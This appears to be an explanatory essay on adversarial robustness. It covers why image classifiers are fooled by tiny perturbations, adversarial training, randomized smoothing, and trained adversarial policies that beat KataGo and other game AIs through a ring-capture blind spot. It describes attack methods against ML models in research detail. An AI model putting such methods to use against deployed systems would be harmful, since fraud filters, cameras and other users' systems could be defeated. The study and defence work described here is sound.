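Many researchers first blamed the complicated, non-linear shape of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If nobody may change any pixel value by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Then:

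Change in score = n × m × ε

- n is the number of pixel values.
- m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.
- ε is the largest change allowed to any one value.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and each value may change by 1/255, the smallest step a standard image file can record. The score can then move by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model was 95% confident that the picture showed a cat rather than a dog, its score was the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, about 2.94. Lowering the score by 5.9 gives −2.96, or 5% confidence in "cat".

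If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If every weight has the same size, the score typically moves by √n × m × ε, about 0.015, and the model's confidence stays within about a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. The deliberate change moves the score 388 times as far, although both alter every value by the same amount.

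This is why a classifier that tolerates random noise may still be vulnerable to attack. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a random change lowers the confidence to 50% in this example is below one in 10^8000. A tester could try noisy copies indefinitely without seeing an error, even though a deliberate change of the same size reverses the answer. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C measure average error over distortions that aren't designed to fool the classifier, so a classifier can score well and still fail completely in the worst case.

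Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap in a real network. They altered images of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, leaving them readable to people. A previously very accurate network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, and two networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of deliberately altered digits.

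Linear models are easy to fool. One that confused 3s and 7s only 1.6% of the time was wrong 99% of the time when the images were deliberately altered. Deep networks are not linear overall, but many are made of linear pieces, each covering a small region of possible inputs. The linear explanation requires a picture and its altered copy to lie in roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that many pieces seemed to lie between the two pictures, which refutes the strict version of the explanation. A looser version may still be right, because a function can slope in much the same direction across many pieces, so small changes would still add up.

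### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The linear account also doesn't explain why training would produce weights that respond to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the patterns are worth learning. It defines a feature as any number computed from the input. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for picture x, adjusted so that its average over all pictures is zero.

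- **Useful feature:** the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so the feature helps to predict the answer.
- **Robustly useful feature:** the average stays above zero even after someone makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture.
- **Useful non-robust feature:** it helps on ordinary pictures, but small changes can remove or reverse its connection with the answer.

Suppose the values for ear shape and a faint texture both average 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. If tiny pixel changes can move the ear-shape value by only 0.1, it still indicates the right animal. If they can move the texture value by 0.8, an attacker can lower the average cat's texture value to −0.3, which indicates a dog. Ordinary training doesn't favor ear shape over texture, because both features predict the label equally well.

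To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and trucks. For each picture, they chose a wrong label at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and then recorded the label as correct. A person would see a normal dog labelled "truck". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have scored little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

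| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the harder test. If every dog in the training set is labeled "truck", a classifier that learned what dogs look like would call ordinary dogs trucks. The new classifier was still right far more often than chance, so it must have learned from the faint patterns. Some visible information might have leaked into the random-label set, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh that found only a small effect.

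In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-label test on five kinds of medical image. A classifier trained only on altered images with wrong labels was 59% accurate on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% accurate at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attack, which rely mainly on robust features. The table gives accuracy averaged over the categories.

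| Pictures | Network | Undistorted | Blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Attack-resistant | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retina scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retina scans | Attack-resistant | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Non-robust features therefore helped on familiar pictures and hurt on distorted ones, except with the pneumonia X-rays. The result comes from small pictures with artificial distortions. Mouton and colleagues didn't train their networks on distorted pictures, though doing so might have narrowed the gap.

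*Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead a network even when nobody has altered the picture. It identifies ordinary test pictures on which attack-resistant networks do better than standard ones. It also summarises an objection from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that these features are useful only to networks trained on labelled examples. If so, they are closer to shortcuts than to real properties of cats and dogs.

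Some adversarial examples don't use such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built examples that fool one network but don't carry over to others, and that a new classifier learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate class. The experiments with wrong labels show that predictive patterns are one cause of vulnerability, but don't rule out others.

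### Features that share neurons

A third explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference:

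Reading for feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × oᵢⱼ, summed over every other feature i

- aⱼ is how strongly feature j is really present.
- aᵢ is how strongly another feature i is present.
- oᵢⱼ is the overlap between the directions of features i and j, which is zero at right angles.

On ordinary inputs, few features are present at once, so their overlaps add up to little. But suppose "ostrich" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the ostrich reading, as much as a fully present ostrich feature would. Like the linear argument, this account explains the error as a sum of small contributions, but it places that sum inside the network and predicts which changes will work.

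Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing how rarely each one occurred. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attack also reduced superposition. In one comparison, a network without this training had twice as much interference between features as one with it.

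Researchers could not control overlap in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they relied on indirect signs. They trained a second program to rebuild the classifier's internal activity from a limited number of features. The program was more accurate for attack-resistant versions of the classifier, which suggests that those versions have less overlap. In the classifier's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

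Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to choose among many classes after squeezing the input through a narrower layer, then used the overlaps to calculate the most damaging change for each input. A standard attack found changes that closely matched the predicted ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about zero. When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

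The evidence that superposition causes this vulnerability is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between classes to predict an attack's side effects, such as making a truck look less like a horse while turning it into a car. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when ten classes passed through a layer of two neurons, but only 0.16 when the layer had ten neurons, although attacks still succeeded. Interference between classes in that layer can't explain most of what happened in the wider network. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

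*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that training against attacks reduces superposition when a task is demanding for the network's size, but that networks with plenty of spare capacity can respond by using more features. This complicates the idea that superposition is the main cause of these errors, because if it were, the training should always reduce it.

### How close every picture is to every label

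Another account concerns the set of all inputs that a network labels "cat" with high confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many independent directions this set extends in. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, but real photographs of one category vary in only roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on how they are measured. For an ordinary network, the corresponding set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and most of the inputs in it look like random noise to a person.

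A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture. In a simplified mathematical model, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set is about 500 when the set has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. The squared distance between two random pictures is about 512. An attacker therefore needs to make only a small change to almost any picture to get the system to label it "cat".

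Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 networks. The networks that resisted attack better had sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets were further from random pictures. Even the most resistant networks had sets with about 250 dimensions by one measure. CLIP had the same problem, and its set for a string of gibberish was about as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

These are correlations, because nobody has yet reduced the dimensions directly to see whether networks become more resistant. Saying that the "cat" region lies close to every picture is also nearly the same as saying that a small change can make the network label any picture a cat. The result is mostly useful for measuring how far networks are from human perception, and it doesn't explain how training produces such a region.

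The explanations differ mainly over which cause is most important. A single network could learn faint predictive patterns, store them with overlapping directions, and respond to each nearly linearly. Stevinson and colleagues likewise say the field recognises several contributing causes. The predictive-pattern explanation has the strongest direct test on ordinary image data, in which classifiers learned real categories from pictures whose visible content did not match their labels.

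### Transfer between models and physical objects

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different design or different training data. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network and tried them on a smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise stronger than these alterations caused no errors in either network. Across the pairs of models they reported, the share of altered images that the second model misclassified ranged from 2% to 87%.

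Shared features are a natural explanation for this transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred examples. Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the structure of the data. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the data allowed networks to arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when it required nearly the same arrangement in all of them. An attacker without access to a system may therefore be able to fool it with examples made for a similar one, but this won't always work.

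Altered inputs can also cause errors after being printed. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of the photographs. Anish Athalye and colleagues later 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

Physical attacks are harder because the attacker doesn't control the camera, the light or the viewing distance. Jiajun Lu and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network correctly classified most photographs of altered stop signs taken from different distances and angles. The turtle shows that careful design can overcome some of this variation. But in 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the traffic-sign systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions of particular systems, but overall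 success rates were much lower than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so hiding the sign for a moment has little effect.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence changes what training minimises. Ordinary training reduces the average penalty L on the examples as they are. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out a different goal:

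Minimise the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over every change δ in the set Δ

- x is a training example, y is its right answer, and f is the model.
- δ is a change to the input.
- Δ is the set of changes the defence must withstand, such as all those that move no pixel value by more than 8/255.

Training alternates between searching for the change within Δ that raises the penalty most for each example and adjusting the parameters to reduce the penalty on the altered examples. The search has to start again after each adjustment because the new parameters have new weak points. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

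In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on images with small changes chosen to cause the most error. This reduced its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise had failed. When the adversarially trained network did err, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares defended image classifiers. Its main test uses CIFAR-10 pictures and allows changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of strong attacks.

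| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018 entry) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Current best | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained with 300 million computer-generated pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. It gets about 6% of ordinary pictures wrong, and an attacker can make it fail on another 20%. Results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leading network on RobustBench classifies 42.66% of pictures correctly under attack.

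The gap to 100% accuracy slightly overstates the problem, because some of the permitted changes make the original object hard to recognise in such small pictures. In a small trial, the leading network's developers showed people the altered pictures that had fooled it, and estimated that human accuracy on this test would also level off near 90%.

Robust accuracy is an upper bound, because it counts the pictures on which the attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 75.28% in the standard test, which would have put it first, but a more suitable attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences scored below 2%.

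The cost in ordinary accuracy looks small in the table, at about one percentage point. But the undefended network there is much smaller than the current leader and did not train on the extra pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended networks with undefended ones. For networks tested against small changes to every pixel value, the averages were:

| Test | Robust accuracy | Points lost against the same or a similar design | Points lost against the best undefended network |
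|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The last column partly reflects better designs and more training data, so the column before it is a fairer estimate of how much the defence itself lowers accuracy. That estimate is still imperfect, because about half of the matched comparisons used a related design when no figure existed for the exact one. The ten most robust ImageNet networks were on average 13.1 points less accurate than the best undefended one, so the loss is not limited to weak defences.

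The predictive-pattern account explains this loss of accuracy well. If faint patterns help the network label ordinary pictures, a defence that stops it from using them takes away information. Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. Goodfellow and colleagues' training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, and Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial problems in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

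### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because the attacks that failed may not be the best ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) offers a guarantee for a region around each input. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The system's answer is the label that comes up most often. If this label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture can't overturn the vote. The guaranteed radius is:

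R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- R is the distance within which no change can alter the answer. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.
- p_A is the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up.
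- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities, which has a flat boundary with the winning label on one side. Moving the picture a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the winner's position on the bell curve by r/σ and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount. In the example, a move of 0.64 shifts each position by 1.28, so both reach 0, a probability of 50%, and the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same probabilities would tolerate at least as large a move.

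The method turns tolerance of noise into tolerance of attack, but the guarantee covers only changes much smaller than the noise. For a picture with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the picture a distance of 194, about 300 times the guaranteed radius of 0.64. That radius covers a change of one tenth of the brightness range to any 41 values. It doesn't cover the earlier example, in which every value changed by 1/255, because that change has a length of about 1.52.

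The system also has to estimate p_A from a sample. If it runs the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies and all of them get the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.9. That would cover the earlier example, but it takes 100,000 runs for one picture. More noise increases the radius for a given margin, but it also hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes and the margins shrink.

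### Changes outside the defended region

Both defences require someone to choose in advance which changes count as small. Rotating a photograph or putting a sticker over part of a sign can leave the object obvious to a person but still put the image far outside the region, because many pixel values change a lot. An opponent of a game-playing system attacks with legal moves, which a limit on pixel changes doesn't cover. Developers can repeat adversarial training for other kinds of change, but only for those they think of.

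A smoothing certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If 90% of the noisy copies of a dog picture get the label "truck", the system will certify "truck" with the same radius of 0.64. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so it can't detect a shortcut or a shift in the data.

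## Does superhuman skill at one task make a system robust?

Image classifiers might be easy to attack only because they aren't good enough yet. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human in ordinary play, and they learned by playing against opponents that played to win. If skill makes a system robust, these programs should be hard to attack.

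### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program with public code and networks. Like AlphaZero, it trains by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a tree search. The search follows a promising move, a promising reply and so on until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

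### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure of worst-case performance called exploitability. For a player π, it is:

Exploitability(π) = max U(o, π) − v, where the maximum is over every possible opponent o

- U(o, π) is the opponent's average result against π, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.
- v is the best average result that any opponent could get against a perfect player. It is 0.5 if the players take each colour equally often.

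A Go system's exploitability is how far the best possible opponent's win rate against it exceeds 0.5. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against the system, its exploitability is at least 0.47. The true figure could be higher, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions and nobody can check every opponent.

Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a strategy with zero exploitability, but simpler forms may not. Suppose a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors trains against a copy of itself. It learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it but loses every game to an opponent that plays the countering move. The game is non-transitive, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Some researchers have argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so a player who beats the champions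 should also beat anyone the champions can beat.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether KataGo, a superhuman Go program, was robust by training a second program to beat it. They froze KataGo's network, so it could not learn from its losses. The attacker could run the network on any position but could not read its parameters. It started with random parameters and trained only on its own moves. When looking ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's to predict the replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

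The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), some Go players dismissed the result because it seemed to depend on quirks of those rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until its pass could no longer affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

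They trained a new attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of the computation spent on KataGo. It found a completely different weakness.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

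With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search clearly helped it against the attacker, but the attacker still won more often than not when KataGo used ten million visits, an impractical number that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. That result comes from only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

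The attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The test was slightly unfair to the attacker because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, but it also lost to other amateurs. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Cycles like this were expected to fade as players got stronger.

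### Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones

The attacker first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a large ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring, too late for KataGo to save it.

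Wu gave a likely explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board received information only from its neighbours. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can go round again. If the ring has six liberties, the network might count 12 or 18 and treat a group in danger as safe.

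Wu reported that KataGo usually judged the position correctly again if someone edited it to break the ring, even if the group inside stayed surrounded. Small rings cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can recognise them. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the faulty counting method would work in over 99.9% of games. It would then be a shortcut like those in image classifiers, and training did almost nothing to push the network towards a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

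Wang and colleagues also found some evidence inside the network. They compared positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The network's activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few parts of the 26th.

### Human players reproduce the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

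Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman in ordinary play. A human who beat the world's top-ranked player 3.5% of the time would be among the best 250 players in the world, according to a team member's calculation in the essay's discussion. People have since used the ring strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

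People could learn the attack easily, but nobody is known to have used it in the three years after KataGo's release, even though the program was popular with professionals and amateurs. Finding the attack took thousands of days of processor time. Games against ordinary opponents, even strong ones, were not an effective way to look for it.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which an attacker was building a ring. This is a mild form of the adversarial training used for image classifiers. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one of the new networks, but after further training it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

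Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer networks and tried two other defences. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

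They trained new attackers against each defended system. Where they report the computation used for an attacker, the last column compares it with the total used for its target.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | – |
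| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same network | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% | – |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gave up two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal, so one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids.

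After the nine rounds, the network usually beat all the earlier attackers if it used at least 16 visits. However, the new attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, and Tseng and colleagues say a novice can easily learn how. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general pattern.

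Training on hand-made positions can fix some weaknesses. Go programs used to misplay a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and KataGo's developers corrected this by training the program on examples of it. An opening is easier to cover with examples because it has far fewer variations than a ring of stones, which can take many shapes and appear almost anywhere on the board.

The transformer result shows that convolution can't be the only cause, as part of Wu's explanation would suggest, although it may make the error easier to learn. The transformer system was roughly as strong as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Yet even the original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The evidence still fits Wu's other point, that large rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn about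 them. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because training against an opponent with the same strengths and habits does little to encourage exploration of unusual positions.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the original attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. But Tseng and colleagues' experiments suggest that stopping a known attacker is easier than stopping new ones.

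### More search and more expensive attacks

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, reports that the ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, even after much more training. By contrast, the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the unprotected KataGo at high visit counts.

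Attacks came to need more computation at only some levels of search. At 256 visits, the new attacker won over 60% of games against the nine-round network after about 500 days of processor time, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat an undefended KataGo. The new attacker had a head start because its training began from an early version of the original, but nine rounds of defence had still done little to protect KataGo when it searched only briefly.

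Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks to train on. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. This is consistent with the small percentages in the table, which compare each attacker's computation with the total used to train its target, including the original Go training. Finding varied attacks with less computation would therefore help the defence.

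A system that never changes is also easier to exploit, so Tseng and colleagues suggest updating it while someone is attacking it. A human who lost to the same trick twice would probably look for a counter before the third game, but a frozen KataGo network will keep losing to it.

### What "superhuman" should mean

*Go has been un-solved*, the essay where Wu's explanation appeared, concludes from the attack that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. Its writer agreed to change the title after readers objected to "un-solved". In game theory, a game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, and nobody had done that for Go.

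Another objection was that a computer had found the winning strategy, using a great deal of computation, and people had only carried it out. That seems a weak reason to discount the wins, since chess professionals also prepare with computers and we still credit them with the games they win. Pelrine also had to adapt a general strategy to each new position, which takes more than memorising a list of moves.

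Wu described strong Go programs in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation behind the attacks, has started calling these programs "typically superhuman".

Tseng and colleagues describe a standard called human robustness, which a system meets if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo clearly fails this test, since amateurs can see that the ring is in danger. This standard is fairer than requiring a superhuman system to be unbeatable by any opponent, which no human is either. Nobody has trained a program for millions of games against a frozen copy of a Go champion, so we don't know what weaknesses it would find.

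A match in July 2026 shows how much the two kinds of performance can differ. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

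Shin lost the first game heavily, won the second by 4.5 points and then won the decider. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treats this as a milestone, but it doesn't prove that humans have caught up. In the second game, Shin planned to settle much of the board early and protect the lead his handicap gave him. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten KataGo even though he gave KataGo a nine-stone handicap. The comparison is rough because the two players faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions.

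### KataGo's current networks

KataGo has improved since these attacks. Its training site added a very strong new network in April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that transformer-based networks were released later. The newest system Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to these networks. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer than theirs would be immune.

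Higher ratings wouldn't show that a network is robust. The site rates each network through games against a variety of other KataGo networks, partly "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". This measures ordinary strength better than games against a single rival would. But if the rival networks never build the dangerous rings, a network can get the highest rating without learning to defend against them. Measuring exploitability requires training new attackers against the current network.

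### Attacks on other game-playing systems

The weakness is not unique to KataGo. In separate work, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero's Go system. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the target played without search and 65% when the target used 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the target was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

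ByteRL won the 2022 competition in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players can't see each other's hands. It chooses moves with a neural network and no search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated an earlier attack by training an opponent against a frozen ByteRL, and the opponent's win rate settled at about 90%.

Rubin also built a system that guesses which cards the opponent might hold, plans a turn, and tests the plan against many of these guesses. One version won 50.5% of games against ByteRL, so the two were about equally strong. A trained attacker won only 61.9% of games against a version with this kind of search, 28 percentage points less than against ByteRL. Systems of about equal strength can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit.

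Rubin's result agrees with the Go evidence that search helps but doesn't remove the problem. But more search was not always better, since a version that checked 64 possible sets of hidden cards lost more often to its attacker than one that checked 16. The tests used a fixed pool of 32 decks, told the search systems which cards were in the opponent's deck, and allowed less search than the competition's time limit would. ByteRL was the best program in one competition, but it may not be superhuman.

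In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied small poker-playing programs trained by self-play. An attacker learned which legal moves to take away from them. In the largest game, the average result fell from −0.09 to −3.00 per hand under this attack, compared with −0.63 when moves were removed at random. This is a weak parallel to Go, because Kujur's attacker restricts its target's moves, while KataGo's attackers win with ordinary legal moves.

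Some other training methods aim more directly to make a program hard to exploit. One keeps a growing population of opponents and trains new players against a mixture of them. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that plays all three moves equally often gives a program no reason to switch from rock to paper, so the endless cycle can stop. Programs built with related methods have beaten professionals at poker and performed well at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a larger tree of possible games than Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest such methods for Go but did not test them. The methods might discover rings and similar attacks automatically, but they would need more computation than ordinary self-play.

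## How does brittleness shape the security of a narrow system?

An attack on KataGo only makes it lose a game, but someone can profit from the same kind of weakness in a fraud filter or a security camera. How much the weakness matters depends on the system's security profile: who can attack it, through what channel, with how much effort and with what consequences.

### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, such as a car misreading a road sign in fog, while security concerns harm that someone causes deliberately, for example by putting stickers on the sign.

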